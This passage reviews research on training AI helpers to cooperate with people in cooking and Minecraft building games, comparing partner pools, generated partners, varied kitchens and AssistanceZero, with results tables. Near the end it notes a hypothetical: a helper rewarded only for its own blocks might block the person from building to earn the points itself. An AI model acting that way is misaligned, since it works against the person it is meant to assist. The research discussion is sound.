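The evidence suggests that, with a lot of computing, a varied artificial pool can train a better helper than a single clone made from a few human games. It doesn't show that human data would add nothing to such a pool. Fictitious Co-Play has become a common baseline for newer methods.

### Partners who want something else

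All 32 agents in the pool had learned to earn as many points as possible. Strouse and colleagues warned that their method could produce poor partners if people approach a task in a way the reward doesn't reflect. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where this happens.

In the Distant Tomato kitchen, a soup needs three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup earns 20 points, and a mixture earns nothing. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is faster to make. Every agent in a Fictitious Co-Play pool therefore learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the helper. When a person put tomatoes in a pot, the helper added an onion and ruined the soup.

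More seeds wouldn't fix this, because every agent trained for points has the same reason to avoid tomatoes. An early snapshot might pick one up by accident, but it wouldn't keep doing so. The agents in the pool differed in skill and in how they divided the work, but they all pursued the same goal.

#### Giving each partner its own reward

Yu and colleagues call their remedy Hidden-Utility Self-Play. They first train pairs of agents in which one agent receives the normal points and the other receives a hidden reward of its own:

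hidden reward = w₁ × (count of event 1) + w₂ × (count of event 2) + …

The events include picking up a dish, putting a tomato in a pot and serving a soup, and the weights w are drawn at random from a short list. For example, a partner that gets +10 for each tomato it puts in a pot, −10 for each soup it serves and nothing for the team's points will keep filling pots with tomatoes and leave the serving to someone else.

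In the kitchens without tomatoes, six weights with two or three possible values each give 216 combinations. Yu and colleagues trained 36 such partners per kitchen. Many were alike, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so they kept 18. They chose these one at a time, each time adding the partner that caused events at rates most different from those of the partners already chosen.

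The pool also included 18 partners that did play for points. They came from maximum-entropy training, a variant of Fictitious Co-Play that gives agents a bonus for making the pool as a whole less predictable. The bonus is zero in a situation where all the agents go left, and proportional to ln 2 (about 0.69) where half go left and half go right. The finished pool of 36 was frozen, and a helper with memory then trained for the normal points with partners drawn at random from it.

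Yu and colleagues also prove that for any policy that depends only on the current situation, there is a hidden reward that would produce it. The proof uses agents that seek unpredictability as well as reward, and so choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/α), where α sets how much weight they give to unpredictability. For example, an agent choosing between going up and going left will do so with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 if the actions have values α ln 0.9 and α ln 0.1. In a longer task, the reward for each action must also account for the agent's expected future reward.

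This result gives the method only limited support, because the reward it constructs may need a separate value for every action in every situation, whereas the method uses a handful of weights. A designer also has to choose which events to weight, and leaving out events that involve tomatoes would produce no agents with a preference for tomatoes. The proof also doesn't cover people who adapt to the helper during the game.

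#### Results with scripts, clones and people

The clearest improvement came with a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in pots. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, helpers from three earlier methods averaged 16 to 23 points with this partner, and the new helper averaged 278. Across ten combinations of script and kitchen, the new helper was always the best or within 5 points of the best.

When paired with the human clones from 2019, the helper trained with partners whose goals varied did hardly better than the earlier methods. In Counter Circuit, for example, it averaged 107 points and the maximum-entropy helper averaged 110. Yu and colleagues found that the clones divide the cooking and serving in fewer ways than real players do. A developer who tested only with clones would have seen almost no reason to vary the partners' goals.

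Sixty volunteers then tried the helpers, twelve in each of five kitchens. Over 90% had never played the game. The researchers made each helper pause for seven timesteps before every action, because people in earlier trials had disliked much faster partners, which left them little to contribute. The volunteers first played freely and ranked four helpers by how much they assisted. Then they played 24 games, aiming for the highest possible score.

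People ranked the new helper first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked the maximum-entropy helper higher. In the scored games, the four helpers did about equally well in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, the new helper earned about 20 points more per game than its closest rival, equal to one extra soup, and passed onions across the counter more often.

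In the two kitchens with tomatoes, the helpers also behaved differently. The table gives averages per game.

| Measure | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | Hidden rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: wrong ingredients added to a tomato soup | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Distant Tomato: tomatoes added to a tomato soup | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Distant Tomato: points when the person preferred onions | 344 | 325 | 340 |
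| Many Orders: points | 317 | 321 | 383 |
| Many Orders: soups taken from the middle pot | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

The older helpers never added a tomato to a person's tomato soup. The new helper did, and it scored almost as well as the older ones with people who preferred onions. Some people used tomatoes even when told to score as high as possible. They may have liked tomatoes or not realised that onions were faster, but in either case adding an onion ruined their soup.

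Yu and colleagues designed Distant Tomato to expose this failure, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. They also gave all the helpers in that kitchen training bonuses for joining in with a tomato soup. The older helpers learned nothing from these bonuses, presumably because their partners almost never started one. The bonuses probably made learning easier for the new helper, so hidden rewards may not fully explain its success.

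### When more variety stops helping

Varied partners make training harder. Yu and colleagues usually ran 300 games in parallel. When they ran only 50 or 100, training became unstable, and in three kitchens it failed, because each update was based on a few very different partners and the updates conflicted.

A larger pool could also produce a worse helper. When the researchers kept all 36 partners with hidden rewards and added the 18 that played for points, the score with human clones in Coordination Ring fell from 160 to 139. They blamed the near-duplicates they had not filtered out. But another helper, trained with 36 unfiltered partners and none of the 18 others, scored 158, so duplicates alone don't explain the drop. Perhaps 54 partners were too many for the helper to learn to handle in the same training time.

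*PECAN* (2023) gets more variety from a pool without enlarging it. For each round of training, it creates a partner by averaging the action probabilities of several frozen policies of similar skill, using random weights. A second network estimates from earlier games whether the partner's skill is low, medium or high, and gives the helper this estimate. When paired with a human proxy, the helper trained with both parts beat the maximum-entropy helper in all five kitchens, and 15 human players rated it as more adaptive. When a person blocked its way to the onions on the right, it went to those on the left, while the maximum-entropy helper waited.

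Without the skill estimate, however, the helper did no better than the maximum-entropy method, even though it still trained with blended partners. The extra variety seems to have been useful only when the helper could estimate its partner's skill.

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) varied how erratic the robot's partner was. It simulated a robot and a person who repair two devices in a small grid. The person must first fetch a part, and then both must do the repair at the same place and time. The robot doesn't know which device the person wants to repair first and can't see whether they have a part.

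The researchers computed a fixed policy for the person instead of learning one from recordings. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's expected long-term value and T, the temperature, sets how erratic the person is. If one of two actions is worth 1 point less than the other, the person picks it about 3% of the time at T = 0.3, about 12% at T = 0.5, and never at T = 0. The researchers then computed the robot's best response to the person at each of these temperatures.

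Ten people played eight rounds with each of the three robots. The table compares their success with that of simulated people whose temperature was 0.5.

| Temperature of the robot's partner model | Success with simulated people | Success with real people | People who liked this robot best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 16% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 79% | 81% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 4 |

The partner model needed some unpredictability because people often forgot to fetch a part and had to go back for it. The robot whose plan assumed a perfect partner couldn't respond to this and got stuck, while the other two robots usually recovered.

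The most erratic model produced the best robot for erratic simulated people, but not for real people. The researchers suggest that planning for too erratic a partner may make a robot seem indecisive. If the person might go anywhere next, the robot can do better by waiting before it commits to a device, but this may frustrate someone who is already heading to that device.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The gap between 81% and 75% is about five rounds out of 80, and the preferences would have been equal if a single participant had changed their mind. Participants gave the same spread of answers for both robots when asked how well they and the robot had adapted to each other. The researchers say they need more participants to check the idea. Their results do show that replacing the perfect partner with a moderately erratic one helped people a great deal, and that making the partner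 even more erratic did not help them further.

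## Generated partners and varied kitchens, 2024 to 2026

A partner pool is limited in size, and adding a partner usually takes another training run or more recordings. Liang and colleagues replaced the pool with a model that generates new partners on demand. Five months later, a team that included three of the same researchers reported that helpers trained without any frozen partner, in kitchens that kept changing, could work with people.

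### Generating new partners

Liang and colleagues call their method GAMMA. It starts with recorded games, either between people or between the members of an artificial pool. A variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks, learns from these recordings:

- The encoder takes a recorded game and summarises one player's style as a point z, a list of 16 numbers.
- The decoder takes z and what the player has seen and done so far, and gives the probability of each possible next action.

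Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[Σ_t log p(a_t | z, history)] − β · KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

The sum is high when the decoder gives a high probability to the actions a_t that the player took. KL measures how far the encoder's points differ from a standard normal distribution, a cloud of points centred on zero, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the encoder could give every recorded game its own isolated point, and the points in between would mean nothing. The penalty packs the styles together, so a point between two known styles is likely to produce a plausible mixture of them. For example, a point between a cook who carries every onion round the counter and one who passes every onion across it might produce a cook who does some of each.

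To train the helper, the program draws a random z from the cloud at the start of each episode, and the decoder plays the partner with that z until the episode ends. The decoder's parameters stay fixed, so each generated cook is a frozen partner with consistent habits. The helper doesn't see z and learns by standard reinforcement learning.

Many of the generated cooks may play in ways that no person would. A few human recordings can reduce this problem. The encoder turns the recordings into points, and the program draws partners from a cloud centred on the average of those points instead of on zero. The cloud is still as wide, so the partners vary as before, but more of them resemble people. Liang and colleagues also continued the generator's training on the human games. In an early round of testing with people, updating only the decoder worked well in both kitchens. Updating the encoder as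 well led to a score of 92 points in one kitchen, compared with 83 for the decoder alone, but only 34 in the other, compared with 104. They attribute the low score to having too few human games in that kitchen.

### Eighty people and nine helpers

In the main study, 80 people recruited online played one-minute games with nine helpers in random order. The study used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second has the same shape as the first but offers tomatoes as well as onions, and a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup.

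The helpers were trained with partners from four sources, with and without the generator, plus a combination of artificial and human data. One source was CoMeDi, which builds a pool of agents with different conventions by rewarding them for scoring badly with one another. The table gives the helpers' average scores with people.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generated |
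|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi pool | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy pool | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy pool and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

Generated partners produced a better helper in seven of the eight direct comparisons, although the gain with the maximum-entropy pool in Counter Circuit was not significant. But the generator can't produce behavior that is missing from its recordings. No agent in the CoMeDi pool used tomatoes, so the generated partners didn't either, and both helpers did badly in the kitchen with tomatoes.

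Adding human recordings to the maximum-entropy generator raised the score by 10 points in one kitchen and 5 in the other. The Fictitious Co-Play study had left open whether human data would improve a pool of artificial partners, and this result suggests that it does. Part of the gain may come from longer training, because helpers that used human data trained for 150 million timesteps and the others for 100 million.

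The clone-trained helper easily beat the Fictitious Co-Play helper in both kitchens, the reverse of the 2021 result. The pool here was a quarter of the original size, with 24 partners from eight agents, which may explain some of the difference.

Liang and colleagues report that the best helper beat its strongest competitors by 60% and 43%, but their table of scores shows leads of only 20% over the maximum-entropy helper in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone-trained helper in the tomato kitchen. The 9% lead is not significant (p = 0.43). Some of their other p-values are implausibly small. One is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹³, which would require far more independent games than 80 people playing once with each helper could provide. The ranking of the helpers is therefore more trustworthy than the reported p-values.

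### Following a partner who changes style

A helper trained with generated partners has to work out a new partner's style. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) made this an explicit calculation. They trained a similar generator and sorted its points into clusters, each representing a broad style. During training, they gave the helper its partner's cluster, so it learned a response to each style.

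With a new partner, the helper gives each style a weight and updates the weights after every action:

1. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss). The loss is large if that style made the partner's latest action unlikely, and η sets how fast the weights change.
2. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It takes a small share α of the total and divides it equally among the styles.

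The helper then plays its response to the style with the highest weight. The equal share stops any weight from falling below a minimum, which is 0.01 with four styles and α = 0.04. Without this step, the weight of a style that fitted badly for the first half of a game could fall to one in a billion and take a long time to recover if the partner switched to that style. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner halfway through. The version without the equal share did not adjust, and earned less from then on.

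In the experiment, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds, one with the new helper, one with a GAMMA helper and one with a helper trained directly with the pool. Teams scored significantly higher with the new helper than with either of the others. People also rated it above the directly trained helper for fluency and trust.

With artificial partners, it had come first in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, where neither cook can work alone, the directly trained helper did better whichever pool the researchers used. They suspect that many generated partners were too unskilled to complete a soup there, so a helper training with them seldom earned a reward to learn from. This drawback of varied partners would be harder to see in a kitchen where cooks can do more alone.

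### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, challenged the need for any partner pool. They trained helpers in self-play, the method that had repeatedly produced poor teammates, but gave them a new kitchen in each episode. Their program takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, scatters the pots, onions, dishes and serving areas along them, and sometimes rotates the result. It also checks that the cooks can reach everything they need. It can produce about 10^17 kitchens, and the researchers kept the original five out of training to use as a test.

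They explain the idea with a smaller game. Two agents, one red and one blue, start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. If one square is always at the top and the other at the bottom, sending red up and blue down works as well as the reverse. Each self-play run settles on one of these conventions, so agents from different runs may head for the same square.

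If the squares and starting positions change in every episode, a rule like "red goes up" stops working, because both squares may be below red. The agents need a rule that depends on the current layout, such as taking the square farther from the other agent. A newcomer can coordinate with an agent that follows such a rule without having trained with it. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the original version of the game, which they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for perfect play. They needed a memory, and agents without one never reached a positive score in training.

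The argument is incomplete, because varied surroundings remove conventions that depend on fixed positions but may leave others intact. For example, the rule "red takes whichever square is higher" is arbitrary, but it works almost wherever the squares are.

In the kitchen game, the new helpers could at least cope with unfamiliar kitchens. Helpers trained in a single kitchen, either with Fictitious Co-Play or with the noisy partners of Yan and colleagues, scored zero in each of 100 new kitchens.

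Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. The helper from varied kitchens had trained in neither, while its main competitors had trained in the kitchen where they played. It still scored significantly higher with people than the Fictitious Co-Play helper. It scored lower than the helper trained with noisy partners, but people rated it above every competitor, including on how well it adapted to them and how little it frustrated them.

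The helper also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learned to keep out of the way because doing so helps in any kitchen, even though stepping aside for a slow player can lose points. Which is more useful, this helper or the noisy-partner one, depends on whether a person wants more soups or a more agreeable teammate.

The researchers also varied both the kitchen and the partner, making half of the partner's behaviour random. With unfamiliar AI partners in the five original kitchens, the average score fell from 131 to 28. Training was much slower, and they thought it probably needed a larger network and more time.

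### A frozen pool in varied kitchens

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a combination that worked, which they call cross-environment co-play. It has two stages:

1. Train several agents separately, each in self-play across generated kitchens. Save each agent early, midway and late in its training, as in Fictitious Co-Play, and freeze the copies. The pool came from six agents at these three stages.
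2. Train a new helper. In each episode, draw both a kitchen and a frozen partner at random, and update only the helper.

They also trained the helper to predict the next state of the kitchen. Its network condenses the episode so far into an internal summary. One part of the network uses the summary to choose an action, and another uses the summary and that action to predict the state of the kitchen one timestep later. If the partner is about to drop an onion in a pot, a correct prediction must include that onion in the pot. The helper therefore can't predict well without anticipating its partner, and it can use the same summary to choose its own actions.

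Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar AI partners. A helper trained with the task predicted people's movements better than chance, even though it had never trained with a person. Its predictions were more accurate in higher-scoring games.

The helper also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the helper holds an onion, the nearer pot contains one onion and the other contains two. With a well-trained partner, the helper usually uses the nearer pot, because the partner will probably bring another onion. With a beginner, it tends to fill the pot that needs only one more, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

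#### What the pool adds

In a foraging game, varied surroundings alone did not prepare agents well for new partners. Two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Zhang and colleagues moved the goals between episodes and held back some positions and partners for testing. Agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved. Agents trained in self-play with moving goals handled new positions well but did worse with new partners. When both positions and partners were new, they earned about half as much as the helper that had also trained with a frozen pool of partners.

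Even when the goals moved, each pair had still developed its own convention for choosing between them. A pool of partners exposes the helper to several of these conventions. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the pool, because the self-play agents also lacked the prediction task.

The winning pool in the kitchen game scored lower than three other pools on the usual measure of variety, which is how differently a pool's members act in the same situation. It averaged 0.30 across the five original kitchens, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for maximum entropy and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Training across many kitchens, or the prediction task, evidently mattered more than having the most varied partners.

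#### Results with 73 people

Each of the 73 participants played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, with six helpers in random order. The new helper and the one trained in self-play across varied kitchens had never trained in these two rooms, while the other four had. The new helper still scored significantly higher on average than all five others. Participants also rated it highest for adapting to them and lowest for frustration and for getting in their way.

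The competitors did not include a GAMMA helper or one trained with noisy partners. Omitting the noisy-partner helper matters more, because it had outscored self-play across varied kitchens in the study by Jha and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also tested helpers without the prediction task only with AI partners, so their results with people can't show how much of the advantage came from the pool.

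### Do human proxies and people agree?

Several of these studies scored the same helpers with human proxies and with real people. Zhang and colleagues' best helper came first with both. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods in all five original kitchens, and its best helper also came first with both.

Kang and colleagues create varied partners by penalising them for entering certain situations. For example, a partner that loses points for using the left side of a corridor will learn another route. These partners keep learning while the helper trains, but only by playing with copies of themselves, so they don't adapt to the helper. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of method and kitchen. The new method ranked first in every kitchen, with proxies and with people.

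In GAMMA, the helper that combined artificial and human data did no better than the clone-trained helper when tested with a human proxy, but it scored 91 points against 54 with people in Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues had expected this discrepancy. Scores with a proxy can therefore show a clear winner among helpers trained in other ways and still be too high for a helper that has trained with a similar clone. Yu and colleagues had found a different problem, in which helpers that behaved differently with people looked nearly the same when tested with proxies.

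Researchers also use cross-play, which pairs a helper with agents from other training runs of the same method. The results of Kang and colleagues, averaged here over the five kitchens, allow a comparison between cross-play and games with people.

| Training method | Points in cross-play | Soups delivered per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised situations | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
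| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| Noisy partners | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum entropy | 108 | 2.1 |

The same method ranked first in cross-play and with people, but the rankings below it differed greatly. The two methods with the lowest cross-play scores came second and third with people. In cross-play, both the helper and its partners change from row to row, so a good helper can score poorly because its partners are weak.

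The GAMMA helper also did worse than the maximum-entropy helper here, whereas Liang and colleagues had found that adding the generator improved on the maximum-entropy pool alone. The two teams set up the methods differently, and Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each kitchen. They also list only five training kitchens for their version of cross-environment self-play, so its results are weak evidence of how well training on a vast range of kitchens works.

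### Partners with human limits

In October 2026, Simmons and colleagues described artificial partners with human limits, whereas most artificial partners can react at every timestep and notice every detail. These partners react with a delay, perceive imprecisely, need 120 to 150 milliseconds after each new input before they can start another, and must hold a key for at least 80 milliseconds.

The helper and its partner must land a spacecraft together. The helper controls the main engine and the partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. Simmons and colleagues first trained each partner to fly the whole craft under its own set of limits. They then froze 45 partners and trained the helper with them, using only the partners' side-thruster commands.

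To check whether the limits made the partners play more like people, the researchers compared solo flights by 20 people with flights by agents with and without the limits. Across 22 features of play, the distance from the human group was 4.1 for agents with the limits and 7.4 for agents without them, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.2 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times a second, compared with 1.6 times for agents with the limits and 6.1 times for agents without them.

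People still left both controls unused more of the time than the limited agents did (45% compared with 31%) and took about twice as long to correct a tilt. Physical limits can slow an agent without giving it a person's reasons for waiting.

The next test paired each helper with new artificial partners. Some came from the same procedure as that helper's training partners, and some from the other three procedures.

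| Helper's training partners | New partners of the same kind | Partners of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with human limits | 203 | 267 |
| Frozen population of skilled agents | 278 | 243 |
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 280 | 233 |
| One partner that learned alongside the helper | 243 | 223 |

Only the helper trained with limited partners scored higher with other kinds of partner than with its own, partly because its own kind was the hardest for every helper to work with. When Simmons and colleagues compared pairs of helpers on the same partners, unfamiliar to both, this helper did about as well as the helpers from the skilled population and Fictitious Co-Play. Training with slower, less perceptive partners therefore did not make the helper worse with skilled ones or better overall.

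Simmons and colleagues have not reported results from the study meant to check these rankings with people. They plan to have 100 participants fly 20 landings with each of the four types of helper, using ten separately trained copies of each type.

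## Eight models of a human builder compared in Minecraft, 2025

In nearly all the kitchen experiments, the helper knew what earned points, whereas an assistant to a real person usually has to find out what the person wants. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game in which only the person knows the goal, and used it to compare eight kinds of frozen partner.

### The building game

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The person and the helper share a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 actions when each location and block type is counted separately, though most are impossible at any given moment. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house. The helper sees the blocks and the person's actions but not the blueprint, and the two can't talk.

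The team earns 1 point whenever placing or breaking a block brings the building closer to the blueprint, and loses 1 point for each mistake. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of the houses out of training for testing.

A building helper has to pay attention to the person to tell how high the walls should be, whereas a helper in a cooking game can ignore its partner and still make soup, which always earns points. Earlier games with hidden goals, such as the fruit game of Woodward and colleagues, had fewer than 20 possible goals. The Minecraft task has more than 10^400, too many to consider one by one, so the helper has to combine what houses usually look like with what the person has done so far.

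The helper also needs more information for some jobs than for others. Once the person has marked the outline of a foundation, the helper can safely guess that the middle needs digging out, but to place decorations, it must know the goal in detail. A good helper therefore starts with the jobs it can be fairly sure of, much as a human assistant would. Helping in the game is simpler than most real assistance, because the person's goal is exact and never changes.

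### How the builders were made

To train a helper, the researchers needed a frozen partner that could see the blueprint and build from it. They made eight:

- **Two reward-trained builders** learned to build houses alone by reinforcement learning. One used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, with a bonus for varying its actions. The other used AlphaZero, a method known for mastering chess and Go, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves.
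- **Three clones** learned from 18 recorded episodes by five people. In nine of these, the person built alone. In the other nine, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. One clone learned from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from all 18.
- **Three planners** used a method called piKL, which searches for good moves while staying close to a clone. Each planner started from a different one of the three clones.

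Eighteen episodes is very little data for a neural network. The researchers created more by swapping block types at random, for example turning all the stone into wood in both the building and the blueprint. Without this step, the best clone predicted people's actions much less accurately.

#### Planning close to a clone

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL because clones of strong players are often weaker than the players they copy. Strong players plan ahead, and a network that only predicts the next move may not reproduce the results of that planning. But a program that plans without reference to human play may choose moves no person would. For a single decision, piKL balances the two like this:

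probability of action a ∝ clone(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here clone(a) is the probability that the clone takes action a, Q(a) is the expected reward after that action, and λ sets how much weight the clone's probabilities get. Suppose the clone stands still with probability 0.6 and places the next block with probability 0.4, and the expected reward is 1 point higher for placing the block. The probability of placing it rises to 0.42 with λ = 10, 0.64 with λ = 1, and 0.99 with λ = 0.2.

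The Minecraft planners make a similar trade-off with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation before each real one:

1. The clone gives a probability to each action in the current situation.
2. The search tries the action with the highest value of Q(a) + c × clone(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)). Q(a) is now the average reward found after this action so far, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all actions together. A large c favours the actions a person would probably take.
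3. The program calculates the reward from the blueprint and continues from the new situation in the same way, until it reaches a situation it has not tried before. It then updates the averages for every action along the path.
4. After many such simulations, the builder takes a real action, favouring those the search tried most often.

The planner searches as if the helper will do nothing. It responds to blocks the helper has already placed, but it never leaves a wall unfinished for the helper to complete.

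### Prediction error and building speed

Laidlaw and colleagues measured each builder's error in predicting people's actions as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the builder gave to the action the person took. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and an error of 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000. The table also gives the share of the house each builder completed alone.

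| Builder | Error, person alone | Error, person with assistant | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-trained, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
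| Planner, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| Planner, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| Planner, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-trained builders were far too fast and behaved very unlike people. The PPO builder predicted people's actions worse than a program that gave each of 20,000 actions the same probability, which would have an error of about 9.9. The PPO builder gave most of its probability to actions that people didn't take.

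The clones predicted people best but completed less than half as much of the house in the first five minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues think the clones' small errors compounded over time.

The planners built at close to human speed and predicted people only slightly less well than the clones. Their speed was close partly because the researchers chose c, which they set to 30, with human speed in mind. With c = 50, the planner based on all the episodes had a lower error (1.91 with people building alone) but completed only 36% of the house in five minutes. With c = 10, it completed 60%, but its error rose to 2.28.

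Jacob and colleagues had used planning to improve predictions of human moves in chess and Go. The share of moves they predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated 1900 to 1999, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. The gain in chess was larger for stronger players, who probably plan more. In Minecraft, planning made each clone's predictions slightly worse, especially for people with an assistant. The planners assume that the helper does nothing, which may explain some of the drop.

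### Testing every helper with every builder

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one helper with each builder, then tested all eight helpers with all eight builders for 100 episodes per pair. They measured how much of the house the pair completed and how many blocks the builder placed or broke. A good helper reduces the builder's work without leaving more of the house unfinished.

The median builder took 241 actions alone. It took 176 to 182 with helpers trained with planners and 190 to 204 with helpers trained with clones. It took 212 with the helper trained with the AlphaZero builder and 227 with the one trained with the PPO builder. The median share of the house completed stayed between 84% and 89% in all cases.

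Three of the eight test builders were planners, which could have favoured helpers trained with planners. The next table therefore uses the results of Laidlaw and colleagues to show the average number of actions that each kind of test builder took.

| Helper's training partner | Tested with clones | Tested with planners | Tested with reward-trained builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 189 | 244 | 454 |
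| Reward-trained builder | 185 | 221 | 387 |
| Clone | 163 | 202 | 458 |
| Planner | 165 | 182 | 385 |

Helpers trained with planners were about as useful to clones as helpers trained with clones. But helpers trained with clones saved planners only 42 actions on average, compared with 62 for helpers trained with planners. This is probably because clones build more slowly than planners, so helpers trained with them rarely see a nearly finished house.

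Prediction error was useful for ruling out the worst partners but not for choosing among the rest. The two builders with very large errors produced the two least useful helpers. Among the other six, the three that predicted assisted people less accurately produced the three best helpers. The builder with the lowest error was the clone based on all 18 episodes, whose helper left the median builder with 201 actions. A frozen partner has to predict the next action reasonably well and also make progress as a person would over a whole episode.

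The kind of recording may also matter. The clone made from nine assisted episodes produced a better helper (190 actions) than the clone made from nine solo episodes (204), or even the one made from all 18. A plausible reason is that a helper needs a partner that behaves realistically when someone is helping. But the difference is small. In a separate test of one helper with its own training partner, the researchers reported an uncertainty of ±11 actions, so the order within each kind of builder could easily change.

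An unsuitable partner can also prevent a helper from learning anything useful, as happened with the PPO builder. Every helper, including the one trained with it, made this builder take more actions than it did alone. It completed 96% of the house in five minutes, so a helper had little left to do and little time to work out the goal. The AlphaZero builder did better with a helper trained by a planner (316 actions) than with the helper trained for it (346). In theory, no helper can do better with a partner than the best response to that partner, so training must have stopped well short of the best response.

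All these tests used simulated people. The clones and planners learned from the same 18 episodes, so they may share mistakes that don't show up when one is tested with another, as the three simulated telephone callers of 2005 did. For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the helper trained with the planner based on all the episodes. That planner had the lowest prediction error of the three, and its helper worked well with the other builders.

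### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did nothing

PPO had easily learned to build a house from a visible blueprint, but without one it failed to train a useful helper, even with a good partner. When its partner was the clone based on all the episodes, the PPO helper contributed nothing to the house.

A helper that places a block gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. If it is right with probability p, it gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p is above 50%. At the start of training, it cannot predict what the person is building and is almost always wrong. PPO therefore soon makes the helper less likely to place or break blocks, before it has learned to recognise when doing so would gain points. Once it has stopped building, it no longer gets the experience it needs to improve.

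The shared reward makes learning even harder. The helper receives points for the builder's blocks as well as its own, so its score rises and falls for reasons it hardly controls. Even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point because the goal is hidden. The cooking agents of 2019 had also learned to do little, but they did so to avoid getting in a partner's way. Here the helper did little mainly because wrong guesses lost points.

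Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 versions of PPO training. The best version rewarded the helper only for its own blocks and gave it an extra training signal for choosing the right block type. This helper also had no memory, which is surprising because the evidence about the goal comes from earlier in the game. It built only 7% of the house.

| Helper | House completed | Actions by the builder | Share built by the helper |
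|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Ordinary PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Rewarding the helper only for its own work could also be dangerous. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this helper may have a reason to stop the person from building, so that it can place the blocks and earn the points itself.

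### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero, the method in the last row, extends AlphaZero to games with a hidden goal. With a frozen partner, the problem is already a single-agent one with hidden information, but PPO has to learn what the goal is and what to do about it from the same noisy reward. AssistanceZero learns these separately. Its neural network reads the history of the episode and produces four outputs:

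- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- the probability of each action the helper should consider
- an estimate of the future reward

The helper uses these outputs to plan by search. It simulates an action, draws a likely human response from its predictions and works out the resulting situation. It can't look up the reward, so it averages the reward over the houses it considers possible. For example, if it thinks a location has an 80% chance of needing stone, placing stone there is worth about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. After simulating many possible futures, it takes an action that did well in the search.

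In training, the program has the blueprint and a record of what the frozen partner did next, so it can directly correct the network's predictions of both. The network can therefore learn about houses and people even in episodes where the helper places no blocks. As the network's predictions improve, the search finds actions that are likely to be right, and the network learns to choose them itself.

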